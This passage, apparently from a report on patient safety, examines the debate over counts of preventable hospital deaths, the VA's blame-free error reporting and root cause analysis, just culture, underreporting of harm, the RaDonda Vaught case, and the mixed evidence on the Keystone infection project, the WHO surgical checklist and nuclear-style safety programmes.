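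The meaning of "preventable" is less certain. The New York reviewers had noted whether a reasonably avoidable error *could* have caused the injury, which is easier to establish than whether it did. Troyen Brennan, who led the first New York paper, wrote in 2000 that the reviewing doctors had not judged whether errors caused the injuries (Parsi quotes the passage). This is hard to reconcile with the companion paper, which Brennan co-wrote. His doubt that anyone can make such judgements reliably is more persuasive.

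Clement McDonald and two colleagues at the Regenstrief Institute in Indiana raised the most serious objection. They argued that the New York researchers had no comparison group to show how many of the very ill patients who were injured would have died anyway. They proposed using the death rate among all the patients whose files had a warning sign. Leape correctly replied that this comparison could not work, because death was itself a warning sign and so was enough to put a patient in the group. But his reply did not show how many of the injured patients would have died anyway. He also said that the study had excluded terminally ill patients, although his first paper gives the comatose patient with lung cancer as an example of a death the study counted.

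Leape had better evidence that the reviews missed injuries. Doctors do not record every error in a patient's file, and neither study measured the harm from treatment that never led to a hospital stay. Researchers who followed patients during their care usually found far more injuries than those who read the files afterward. Leape conceded that hindsight could also inflate the count, because reviewers who know that a patient died are quicker to blame the treatment.

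These points suggest that hospitals injured at least as many patients as the Institute thought, but that the number of lives they could have saved was much less certain. Later estimates of preventable deaths have varied even more. The comparison with road deaths was the least defensible part of the publicity, because the New York researchers had advised caution about it eight years earlier.

Harold Sox, one of the critics, did not want the dispute over numbers to distract from the report's message. "Whether the correct number is 44,000 or 4,400, it's too high," he told Relias Media in *Doubt cast on numbers quoted in IOM report*. Either figure would have justified redesigning hospitals, but the report probably would have received less attention with the lower one. Within two weeks of its release, Congress had begun hearings and the president had ordered a study of how to carry out its recommendations.

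### Half as many errors in five years

The committee wanted hospitals and doctors to face enough consequences for errors that they would have to act. It asked Congress to create a Center for Patient Safety within the government's health research agency, with funding of $30 to $35 million a year at first, rising to at least $100 million. The centre would set national goals, fund research and report each year on progress.

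Under the committee's proposal, hospitals would have to report deaths and serious injuries to their state governments, and the committee expected that some of this information would become public. Hospitals could report less serious errors and near misses to separate, voluntary systems that kept the reports confidential. American nuclear plants similarly had to file reports with the NRC and received confidential evaluations from INPO. The Doctors Company objected that compulsory reports would become a database for personal injury lawyers. The committee took this danger seriously and asked Congress to legally protect safety data that hospitals collected for their own use or shared to improve care.

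The committee also wanted regulators, accrediting bodies, professional societies and the employers who buy health insurance to demand safer care, and hospitals to adopt practices already known to work. Given what was already known, it thought it would be irresponsible to aim for less than a 50 percent reduction in errors within five years.

Nobody had a national count of errors against which to measure such a reduction. The two big studies had counted injuries rather than errors, and in only three states. Repeating them every year across the country would have been slow and expensive. After the five years, Leape and Berwick, in *Five Years After To Err Is Human*, credited the report with shifting discussion towards changing systems, but described progress as slow.

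## Reporting medical errors without blame, 1996–2025

To reduce medical errors, hospitals first had to find out about them, and they relied mainly on their staff to report them. Finding errors was harder for hospitals than for nuclear operators, because a nurse who gives the wrong drug may be the only person who knows about it, while nobody can hide an emergency reactor shutdown.

### Why a better ward may report more errors

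In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, then a doctoral student, joined a team of Harvard researchers who were counting drug errors in hospitals. She wanted to know whether well-led nursing teams made fewer errors. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) compared eight hospital units and found higher rates of detected errors in units whose members thought more highly of their nurse manager and of the unit itself. The best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst, according to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*.

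Edmondson then brought in a second researcher to observe the units and interview their staff, without telling him what she had found or suspected. In the two units with the most reported errors, nurses said it was normal to document mistakes and they were not afraid to tell the manager. In other units, managers treated mistakes as misbehaviour. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes a nurse who had made an error: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

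Edmondson concluded that the rate of detected errors depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more when errors have serious consequences. If one ward makes 50 errors a month and reports 40, while another makes 100 and reports 10, a hospital director who sees only the reports would praise the second ward and investigate the first. The same problem affects any count based on self-reporting, including incident reports from AI companies.

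Eight units are too few to show how much of the gap was due to candour, and nobody knew the true number of errors in any of them. Still, the study gives hospitals good reason not to treat a fall in reports as progress. Edmondson also found large differences between wards of the same hospital, which she attributed to particular doctors and nurse managers. A chief executive's policy of openness may therefore change little on a ward where the manager still humiliates people.

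### How the Veterans Affairs hospitals investigate a report

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs more than 150 hospitals, was among the first to build a national system around these ideas. It set up a National Center for Patient Safety in 1998 under James Bagian, a doctor and engineer who had flown twice on the space shuttle. Its hospitals began using the centre's investigation method in 2000.

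Staff at VA hospitals report adverse events and "close calls", the VA's term for near misses. They could also report confidentially to a separate system run by NASA, which already collected such reports from pilots. A patient safety manager at each hospital rates every event for severity and for how likely it is to happen again. "Catastrophic" means death or a major permanent loss of function, "major" a lesser permanent loss, "moderate" a longer stay or more intensive care, and "minor" none of these. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Safety Assessment Code (SAC) Matrix* combines the two ratings into a score from 1 to 3.

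| Likelihood of recurrence | Catastrophic | Major | Moderate | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (several times a year) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Occasional (several times in one to two years) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncommon (some time in two to five years) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Remote (some time in five to 30 years) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The manager scores both the harm that occurred and the harm that plausibly could have occurred. Likelihood is often a guess, so it counts for little in the matrix. Any event that could kill a patient scores 3, even if it might happen only once in 30 years.

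GAO's *VA Patient Safety Program* (2004) gives an example of a reported close call. In June 2002 a nurse in a VA intensive care unit reached into a drawer for liquid Tylenol, a mild painkiller, and found concentrated potassium chloride there as well. The same company made both drugs, and their containers and labels were similar. The nurse told her supervisor and the pharmacy.

Nobody was hurt, so the actual severity was minor. But a nurse in a hurry could have killed a patient by giving them the potassium, so the potential severity was catastrophic and the event scored 3. A score of 3 qualifies an event for a root cause analysis, a structured inquiry into the conditions that made an error likely. For drug errors that could have been serious but were not, a VA hospital may instead review several months of similar events together.

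The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), produced by a panel that Bagian co-chaired, sets out the steps. A team of four to six people starts within 72 hours and finishes within 45 days. The team would interview the nurse but not include her, because colleagues might find it hard to ask awkward questions in front of her. They would visit the unit, chart what happened, compare it with what should have happened, and ask why each difference occurred.

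The team may not give "the nurse was careless" or "she did not follow the policy" as a finding. Douglas Paull, a later head of the VA centre, said in Defense Media Network's *National Center for Patient Safety* that the team must go on to ask whether the person knew of the policy and when they were last trained in it. In the potassium case, the team might find that the pharmacy stocked the drawer without checking for look-alike drugs, and that nobody considered packaging when choosing a supplier.

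The team then proposes remedies. The VA ranks these by how little they depend on people remembering to do the right thing:

| Strength | Typical remedies | In the potassium case |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Changes to buildings or equipment that make the error difficult or impossible; simpler processes | Stop keeping the concentrate on the unit |
| Intermediate | Checklists, software alerts, more staff, separating products that look alike | Store the two drugs in different places |
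| Weaker | Training, warnings, new written rules, asking a colleague to check | Put up a notice about the two drugs |

Each remedy has one named person, rather than a committee, responsible for carrying it out by a set date, and somebody must measure whether it worked.

The nurse received a gift certificate for the cafeteria, and her unit got a plate of cookies. She later saw a poster in the hall warning staff about the two drugs. The rewards probably encouraged other people to report, but warnings such as posters are among the weaker remedies. She wondered whether anyone had told the VA's other hospitals.

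VA teams often proposed weak remedies. *Effective interventions and implementation strategies to reduce adverse drug events*, by Mills, Neily and colleagues, examined 143 VA root cause analyses of drug events from 2004. Of the 657 actions the teams proposed, 25 per cent changed policies or procedures and 22 per cent trained staff, while only 11 per cent added equipment or software. The researchers combined these with actions from group reviews and asked the hospitals' safety managers how well each had worked. Managers were more likely to report improvement after changes to equipment or bedside care, and less likely to report it after training. The correlations were small (around 0.1) and the managers were judging their own hospitals' work, but the direction of the results supports the VA's ranking.

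The VA's system also depended on local attitudes. GAO interviewed 20 randomly chosen doctors and nurses at each of four VA hospitals and found a supportive culture at three. At the fourth, the culture kept many of them from taking part. The national centre could do little directly about such a hospital because it had no authority over individual hospitals, as VA OIG's *Review of Veterans Health Administration's Multi-Tiered Patient Safety Program* (2023) points out.

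Root cause analysis spread widely outside the VA after the main accreditor of American hospitals began requiring it in 1997 for the most serious events. In 2015, Bagian's panel judged that the method had met with "inconsistent success", since the same accidents sometimes recurred in hospitals that had already analysed them. The panel wanted to rename it "root cause analysis and action" because hospitals too often stopped at the analysis.

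### Just culture: whom to punish

The VA's policy of not blaming staff for errors has always had exceptions. If a root cause analysis team finds signs of a crime, drug or alcohol abuse, or a deliberately unsafe act, it hands the case to managers, who investigate separately and may discipline someone. This keeps the safety inquiry from providing evidence against the people interviewed. But the managers still need a way to decide who deserves punishment.

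In *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, Marx (2001), a lawyer who had studied discipline in aviation, criticised a Texas hospital that gave nurses penalty points for drug errors. An error that did no harm added 5 points for its outcome, and one that killed the patient added 70. A nurse with more than 55 points could be dismissed. A well-meaning nurse could therefore lose the job over a single fatal slip, while a drunk nurse whose patients came to no harm stayed at work. Marx thought discipline should depend on the risk a person knowingly took, because the threat of punishment can deter people from choosing to take risks but can't stop them from making slips.

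Marx at first used four overlapping categories: human error, negligence, recklessness and knowingly breaking a rule. In a 2007 interview with AHRQ PSNet, he had reduced them to three, which many hospitals adopted. Human error is inadvertent, such as misreading a label. At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that increases the danger, usually because the person does not see the risk or believes it is justified. Recklessness is consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A chart from the University of Maryland Medical System pairs human error with consoling the person, at-risk behaviour with coaching and recklessness with discipline.

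In one of Marx's cases, a new employee takes blood from a patient early in the morning. The rules require her to label the tubes at the bedside, but the bright light annoys the patient, so the employee turns it off and labels them at the nurses' station. A nurse has left an unlabelled tube there, and the employee mistakes it for one of hers and puts the patient's name on it. The laboratory uses that tube to work out the patient's blood type, and the patient has a fairly severe reaction to the transfusion.

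Picking up the wrong tube was a human error. Leaving the bedside before labelling was at-risk behaviour, because she knowingly broke the rule but saw no serious danger in it. Under the three-part test, her manager should coach her, find out whether colleagues take the same shortcut, and perhaps buy a bedside label printer. In another of Marx's cases, a technician who dislikes her supervisor forges a colleague's initials to avoid asking the supervisor for a required check. The patient gets the right blood and is unharmed, but the technician was reckless and should face discipline. A hospital that punished by outcome would discipline the first woman but not the technician.

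Marx also warned against punishing every deliberate rule violation. One American airline found that staff had knowingly broken company policy in more than half of its maintenance mishaps, mostly by following habits that everyone shared. If the airline had disciplined all of them, the next mechanic would have claimed he followed the manual, and investigators would not have learned about the habit.

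The main objection is that somebody still has to decide which behavior deserves blame. The categories depend on what a person was thinking, which a manager has to infer afterwards. Marx himself notes that people blame an error more when it does more harm. A manager who knows that a patient nearly died may find it hard to believe that the employee saw no danger. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior matters more than where they draw it. In a hospital, that person is usually a manager, who may have caused the employee's shortcut by understaffing the shift.

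The test is still better than the Texas points system because it makes managers ask about intent and working conditions before they punish anyone. But its definitions do not ensure fair treatment. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior* describes hospitals whose leaders can define all three categories correctly but whose personnel policies still set out an unjust disciplinary process.

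### How much harm goes unreported

The inspector general of the US health department investigated how much harm hospital incident reporting systems missed. Reviewers used medical records to identify patients harmed by their care in a national sample discharged in October 2008, all covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. They then asked the hospitals for their incident reports. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) estimated that the systems had captured only 14 per cent of the harm.

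Hospital administrators said that staff had not regarded 61 per cent of the events as something to report. Another 25 per cent were of kinds that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Administrators may not know how frightened their staff are, but if they were right, fear of punishment was not the main obstacle. A nurse who considers an infection a normal complication of surgery would not think to report it. Most of the unreported events would probably have gone unreported even if hospitals had promised not to blame anyone.

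The inspector general repeated the review with patients discharged in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, found that hospitals had captured about 35 per cent of harm events and missed 49 per cent. For the other 16 per cent, it was unclear whether hospitals had captured them.

The later study also counted events that hospitals had found by means other than staff reports. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, reviews of medical records picked up 54 per cent of the captured events and real-time monitoring of patients 40 per cent. The large apparent improvement may therefore have come from hospitals getting better at searching their own data, which would be useful progress but would not show that staff had become more candid.

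Staff had not considered 46 per cent of the missed events to be harm. This was reasonable in some cases, since the inspector general's doctors thought better care could have prevented only 43 per cent of the harm in the 2018 sample. But a hospital that does not record its "normal" complications cannot tell when they become more frequent.

Hospitals also often took no action on the events they captured. The inspector general had enough information to trace what happened after 48 of these events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them and made changes after 11.

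### Confidential reports and public ones

Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act in 2005, giving voluntary error reports the legal protection that the Institute of Medicine had asked for in 1999. Under the Act, hospitals can send information about errors to "patient safety organisations", which look for patterns across many hospitals. Patients' lawyers and licensing boards generally cannot obtain what a hospital prepares for such an organisation, and the hospital may not punish an employee for reporting to one in good faith.

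The protection does not cover the patient's medical record or other documents that exist for a different purpose. A judge can release protected material for a criminal trial after examining it in private and finding evidence of a crime that prosecutors could not reasonably get elsewhere.

Supporters of confidentiality argue, as INPO did, that it encourages candour, and add that staff fear lawsuits. Opponents reply that patients have a right to know what happened to them, and that secrecy protects bad hospitals as well as honest staff. Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right to see hospitals' records of harmful incidents, but a hospital argued in court that the 2005 Act overrode it. In 2017 the state's supreme court disagreed, holding that the Act did not protect records that state law required hospitals to keep.

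Compulsory reporting has not worked well either. By October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia required hospitals to report certain serious events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) checked 94 events that hospitals had recorded in their own systems. State rules covered eight of them, and the hospitals had reported one of those eight. Two of the unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. The numbers are small, but an earlier study found the same pattern, with hospitals reporting three of the 35 events that states required them to report. Confusion about the rules probably explains some of this, and a state that never compares the reports with medical records is unlikely to notice that events are missing.

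Nobody can say whether the voluntary system does better. Hospitals had voluntarily reported seven of the other 79 events to outside bodies, but HHS OIG could not count reports to patient safety organisations because the Act keeps those reports secret even from the inspector general.

The argument also tends to confuse whether reporting is compulsory with whether a report puts the person who made it at risk. Britain's aviation regulator required airlines to report human errors but assured them that its main concern was free and uninhibited reporting. By contrast, doctors in Washington State had little reason to volunteer a mistake. Marx found that state law listed negligence that injures a patient as unprofessional conduct, alongside fraud and the misuse of drugs.

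### The conviction of RaDonda Vaught

On 26 December 2017 Charlene Murphey, aged 75, was waiting for a scan at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee. A doctor had prescribed her a sedative, Versed. A nurse, RaDonda Vaught, typed "VE" into a computerised drug cabinet, which did not offer Versed because it was searching by generic names. Vaught used an override that gave her access to more drugs, and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. She had to mix it from a powder, although Versed is a liquid, and the vial's cap warned that it contained a paralysing agent. She gave Murphey the injection and left, and Murphey died the next day.

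Vaught admitted the mistake as soon as she learned of it. Vanderbilt fired her, reached a confidential settlement with the family, and did not report the error to the state, although the law required it to. The death certificate attributed the death to natural causes. An anonymous tip brought in federal inspectors, whose findings became public in November 2018. At Peach Bottom, too, it had taken a tip to the authorities to force decisive action.

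Prosecutors charged Vaught but not the hospital. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and of gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation. The state nursing board had already revoked her licence, after at first deciding not to discipline her.

On Marx's test, taking the wrong vial was a human error. Using the override was probably at-risk behaviour, since Vaught said nurses there did so every day while the hospital was having computer trouble. The prosecution's best argument was that she had ignored so many warnings that she must have been reckless. The jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her for failing to recognise a risk she should have seen. Hospitals that followed Marx had been telling staff they would not be punished for such a failure, but a hospital can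 promise this only about its own discipline and cannot bind a prosecutor.

Nurses' organisations warned that the verdict would make people hide their mistakes, and some nurses told reporters they were leaving the profession. The fear was reasonable, because Vaught's frank account of what she had done became evidence against her. Whether reporting fell is unknown. The inspector general's 2025 figures are based on injuries that happened more than three years before the verdict, so they cannot be used to measure its effect.

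In 2024 Kentucky passed a law protecting health workers from criminal charges over harm they cause while providing care, except in cases of gross negligence or wanton or intentional misconduct. Under that law, a prosecutor could still have argued that Vaught's errors were serious enough to charge. Manufacturers of drug cabinets also began to offer software that makes nurses type five letters of a drug's name instead of two, so that typing "VERSE" does not bring up vecuronium.

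## Hospital safety programmes and what happened when they were copied, 2002–2017

Hospitals that investigate errors one at a time often produce a separate small remedy for each. In the 2000s some doctors instead picked a common type of harm and tried to persuade every hospital in a region to prevent it in the same way. The two best-known attempts dealt with infections in intensive care and deaths after surgery. Both produced striking results at first, and health systems elsewhere soon copied them, usually with weaker results. Meanwhile, a smaller group of hospitals hired engineers from the nuclear industry.

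### Infections in Michigan

Intensive care patients often receive drugs and fluids through a central line, a thin tube that runs into a large vein and ends near the heart. Bacteria that get in along the tube go straight into the blood. These infections may have killed as many as 28,000 patients a year in American intensive care units, yet many staff there regarded them as a normal part of treating the very sick.

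Peter Pronovost, an intensive care doctor at Johns Hopkins University, thought hospitals could prevent most catheter-related bloodstream infections. In October 2003 he and the Michigan hospital association launched the Keystone project. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes the five practices the project promoted. Doctors were to wash their hands, use full sterile coverings, clean the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoid inserting the catheter in the groin if possible, and remove catheters the patient no longer needed.

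The federal government already recommended all five, and the project made them easy to follow and awkward to skip. Each unit put everything a doctor needed for the procedure on one cart. A nurse watched the doctor insert the line, checked each step against a list and, except in an emergency, stopped the doctor if one was missed. When the project began, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their central-line kits. The researchers wrote to the chief executives asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 56 did.

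Units also started a safety culture programme before they tackled the infections. Staff learned how accidents happen, looked for faults in their own unit's care and studied one fault each month. A senior executive worked with each unit, so that someone who controlled a budget heard about the problems.

The project reported results from 103 intensive care units, which held 85 per cent of Michigan's intensive care beds. It measured infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day. The average rate fell from 7.7 before the project to 1.4 about a year and a half after units adopted the five practices. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. After allowing for differences between hospitals, Pronovost and his colleagues estimated that infections had fallen by 66 per cent.

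The study had no control group, because every unit wanted to take part and to choose its own starting date. Almost half the units supplied no figures from before they began, and nobody checked how often doctors followed the five practices. The missing figures probably do not explain the result, since the estimated fall in infections was larger, at 85 per cent, in the 53 units that reported throughout. The counts are also more reliable because they came from the hospitals' infection-control staff rather than the people trying to prevent the infections. The lack of a control group is a more serious weakness, because infections might have been falling anyway.

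Later research made that explanation less likely. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a randomised trial outside Michigan in which hospitals that used the programme improved faster than the general trend. It also cites a comparison of 95 Keystone hospitals with 364 others in the surrounding region. Deaths in hospital fell more in the Keystone group, but deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly more. So the programme very probably prevented infections, but it is less clear how many lives it saved.

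### More than a checklist

Popular accounts credited the project's success to a simple checklist. *Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) calls this a myth. Mary Dixon-Woods, a British social scientist, and two other researchers worked with Pronovost and another project leader to explain why the project had succeeded. They gave six reasons, most of which concern how the people involved treated one another.

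The first is that hospitals joined because other hospitals had. Forty units signed up at the start, and once word spread it would have been embarrassing to stay out. The second is that staff from different hospitals got to know one another. Up to 500 people attended the project's residential workshops, which were held every six months. The organisers added a cocktail hour and gave out T-shirts that listed every participating hospital.

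Thirdly, the leaders persuaded staff that the infections were a problem they could solve. They told the story of Josie King, an 18-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also showed that some units had far fewer infections than others, which made it hard to argue that nobody could do better.

The checklist, which is part of the fourth reason, reminded doctors of the steps and let a nurse supervise a doctor, a radical change in most hospitals. Doctors complained that it might make them look stupid, and nurses worried about getting their "heads bitten off". Strong evidence for the five practices made it safer for a nurse to object, because she could point to the research instead of relying on her own authority.

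The fifth reason is that each hospital regularly saw its infection rate alongside the other hospitals' anonymous rates. The last is what Dixon-Woods and her colleagues call "hard edges". If a unit failed to send its data, the project's leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive, and if the data still did not arrive, they asked the unit to withdraw. No unit withdrew. The leaders also invited nurses to telephone them if a doctor refused to stop. No nurse called for that purpose, but several said that threatening to call had worked. Some doctors called to complain that the project was stirring up a revolution among the nurses.

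Much of this resembles INPO's use of peer pressure. But the evidence for the six reasons is weak. Nobody had observed the units while the project was running, so Dixon-Woods and colleagues relied on sociological theory and the memories of the project's leaders, who had an interest in the answer. Their explanation also does not establish which of the six reasons mattered most. Its main value was its prediction that a health system would get disappointing results if it copied the checklist and the cart but not the relationships between people.

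### Matching Michigan

England had already begun to test this. Its National Patient Safety Agency, a government body, ran a programme called Matching Michigan from April 2009 to March 2011 in more than 200 intensive care units. The units joined in four groups at different times, so researchers could compare those that had started with those still waiting.

In adult units, the average infection rate fell from 3.7 per 1,000 catheter-days in the first group to 1.48 across all the groups at the end, close to Michigan's 1.4. But each new group joined with a rate already about as low as the previous group's after training. Infections that patients had caught before they came to intensive care, which the programme did not try to prevent, fell just as quickly. Most of the improvement would therefore probably have happened without the programme. Units waiting to join may have started early because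 they knew what was coming, in which case the programme contributed to their improvement too, but that would not explain the fall in infections caught before intensive care.

The English programme used much the same materials as Keystone, but Dixon-Woods and colleagues found that it differed in ways that a list of its components would hardly show:

| | Michigan | England |
|---|---|---|
| Average infection rate at the start | 7.7 | 3.7 (first group of adult units) |
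| Leadership | A university and the state's hospital association | A government agency |
| Meetings | Residential workshops for everyone, every six months | Two training events for each group, then little contact |
| The recommended practices | A new checklist | Mostly government policy since 2007 |
| Counting infections | Infection-control staff from outside the unit | Each unit chose its own method |

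The researchers spent about 910 hours in 19 units, 17 of which were in the programme. The programme transformed one unit, strengthened existing efforts in five and made little difference in the other 11. Staff in only eight of the 17 units understood that somebody should use the checklist while the doctor was inserting the line, instead of filling it in afterwards. Only two units consistently used it during the insertion.

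Staff in many units thought they had already solved the problem. In one, somebody had crossed out the programme's title on a file and written "Exceeding Michigan". Others saw the programme as another order from a government that had spent years setting infection targets and penalising hospitals that missed them. The safety teams meant to lead the programme locally were not always convinced either.

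In the unit that changed most, staff were shocked by how many infections their patients had. A young consultant (a senior doctor) asked experienced nurses to watch him insert lines and interrupt if he did something wrong, to show junior doctors that the rules applied to everyone. Elsewhere, a trainee described inserting lines with no protective clothing except gloves, because one consultant did it that way and would not allow anything else. Measurement did not always help such units. Some dismissed a high infection rate as bad data, and others took a low rate as proof that they had nothing to change, even when they had not counted carefully.

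These findings fit the prediction that copying the materials would not be enough, but they also count against the view that hospitals need a Michigan-style community to prevent infections. The first English units started with an infection rate about half of Michigan's original rate, after years of top-down pressure that their staff resented. Nearly all the units that the researchers visited, including the two outside the programme, cleaned the skin properly and knew the recommended practices. Compulsion had probably helped, although some very hierarchical units stayed that way. A low infection rate is therefore weak evidence of a good safety culture.

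### The surgical checklist

The surgical checklist had more dramatic early success and a worse later setback. The World Health Organization (WHO) developed it with a group that included Atul Gawande, a Boston surgeon and writer. It has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, they confirm who the patient is and where the surgeon will operate. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon says what might go wrong. Before the patient leaves the operating room, a nurse confirms that nobody has left a sponge or an instrument inside the patient.

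*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities including Seattle, London, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. It compared 3,733 patients from before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 from afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share with major complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent. WHO estimated that the checklist could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year worldwide. Britain's health service began a national programme within weeks.

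These percentages are based on small numbers of deaths, fewer than 60 before the checklist was introduced and a little over 30 after. At the four hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

Results from individual hospitals suggest that the checklist helped for different reasons in different places, or that something else was helping too. One hospital in a poorer country had been giving antibiotics at the right time to 30 per cent of the patients who needed them. With the checklist this rose to 96 per cent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent of patients, plausibly because of the checklist. At one hospital in a richer country, 94 per cent of patients received all six of the safety steps that the researchers measured, both before and after the checklist was introduced. Its complication rate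 still fell from 11.6 to 7 per cent. Better conversation within the team might explain that, but so might chance or the extra care people take when they know they are being studied. Haynes and his colleagues found similar results whether or not a researcher was in the operating room, but the teams knew in either case that their hospital was in a study.

### Ontario's mandate

Ontario, Canada, tested the checklist on a much larger scale, without planning to. From July 2010 the province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and nearly all of them adopted one in the preceding two years or so, or soon after. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, covering the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted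 a checklist. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that the death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a fall that was not statistically significant. The complication rate hardly changed, going from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

Supporters of the checklist blamed the way hospitals had used it. After June 2010, hospitals across Ontario reported that they completed it for at least 98 per cent of operations. Lucian Leape, who had made the case for redesigning hospital work in the 1990s, did not believe such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. There was some support for his doubts, since staff at a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory fully completed it for only 39 per cent of operations. Ontario had required hospitals to publish their completion rates but not to train their teams, so a hospital could satisfy the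 government by ticking boxes. But poor preparation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 97 of the 101 hospitals had used some special programme or training to introduce the checklist.

The other defence is that the Ontario study was less negative than it looked. About 60 per cent of the operations were on patients who went home the same day, and a fifth were eye operations. Few such patients die, with or without a checklist. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths in three months, a worthwhile gain from a one-page checklist. The figures are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase. The checklist may therefore have saved lives, but it is very unlikely to have halved deaths in Ontario.

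### South Carolina, and who was right

Unlike Ontario, South Carolina had hospitals join its programme voluntarily and gave them coaching, team training and help from one another. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) compared deaths within 30 days of inpatient surgery at the hospitals that completed the programme with those in the rest of the state. Mathias (2017) reports that between 2010 and 2013 the death rate fell from 3.38 to 2.84 per cent at the 14 hospitals that finished and rose from 3.5 to 3.71 per cent at the other 44. The researchers put the difference at 22 per cent. The rise at the other hospitals accounted for more than a quarter of the growth in the gap between the two groups.

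Gawande told Medical Xpress (2017) that checklists would not save lives if teams treated them as "just ticking a box", but that South Carolina had shown how hospitals could support their teams. Critics were still not persuaded in 2019, when, in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, David Urbach and Justin Dimick argued against the claims made for the checklist and Alex Haynes and Gawande argued for them.

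Urbach and Dimick pointed out that the programme had no effect on deaths in South Carolina as a whole. The benefit appeared only in hospitals that had chosen to join this demanding programme and had completed it. Such hospitals were probably improving in other ways too. Haynes and Gawande accepted that these studies may simply identify teams that are good at improving, but replied that even motivated teams need tools.

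Better evidence came from Scotland, where deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39 per cent during a national safety programme that emphasised the checklist. Deaths did not fall in the same way among patients who had no operation, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals probably does not explain the result. But the checklist was only one part of the programme. As of 2019 there had been only one randomised trial, which took place in two hospitals and found fewer complications but no significant reduction in deaths. The researchers also excluded patients whose teams did not follow the checklist, which could have made the checklist look more effective than it was.

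The first results were almost certainly too good to be typical. Surgeons, editors and governments paid attention to the eight-hospital study because deaths had nearly halved, but when a study records so few deaths, chance can easily account for part of a difference that large. The checklist probably does some good where teams had been omitting basic steps, or where they use it to talk to each other. Keystone also had no control group, but its results are easier to trust because its five practices act directly on the one outcome it measured. Patients die after surgery for many reasons, and most items on the surgical checklist can affect only a few of them.

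### Nuclear engineers in hospitals

Sentara, a group of hospitals based in Norfolk, Virginia, had the more ambitious aim of reducing serious errors of every kind. In about 2002, its largest hospital began working with consultants from the nuclear power industry. Some of them, including the engineers Craig Clapper and Kerry Johnson, later ran a firm called Healthcare Performance Improvement, which took the same approach to many other hospitals.

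The programmes taught hospital staff habits from nuclear control rooms. When taking a risky step, such as injecting a drug, a nurse should stop, think, act and then review the result. Staff should repeat spoken instructions back, and at every level they should have the "questioning attitude" that INSAG had recommended after Chernobyl. Like managers at nuclear plants, hospital managers held a short daily meeting about what had gone wrong and what might go wrong next.

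The consultants also gave hospitals a single measure to watch, the rate of serious safety events. A serious safety event is a departure from expected practice that reaches a patient and causes serious harm or death. Hospitals divide the number of these events by the amount of care they provide to track the rate over time. The rate has the weakness that Edmondson found in drug error counts, because it includes only the events that somebody reports. Somebody also has to decide whether the care departed from expected practice, and a hospital that wants a lower rate can be tempted to decide that it did not.

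Cincinnati Children's Hospital published the most detailed results. *Quality Improvement Initiative to Reduce Serious Safety Events and Improve Patient Safety Culture* (Muething et al., 2012) describes its attempt to cut serious safety events by 80 per cent in four years. The hospital trained staff in preventing errors, changed how it investigated events, kept a database of their common causes and told everyone what it had learned. The rate fell from 0.9 to 0.3 events per 10,000 adjusted patient-days, a measure of the volume of inpatient and outpatient care. The average time between events rose from 19 days to 55, which is a drop from about 19 events a year to about seven.

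This was short of the target but still a large improvement, if the hospital counted the same way throughout. Staff's survey answers about safety culture got worse in the first year before they improved, perhaps because they had just learned what to look for and became more critical of their hospital. A hospital that judged the programme by its first survey might have abandoned it. As in Michigan, there was no control group, so one hospital's experience can't show what would have happened without the programme.

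### An agreement not to compete on safety

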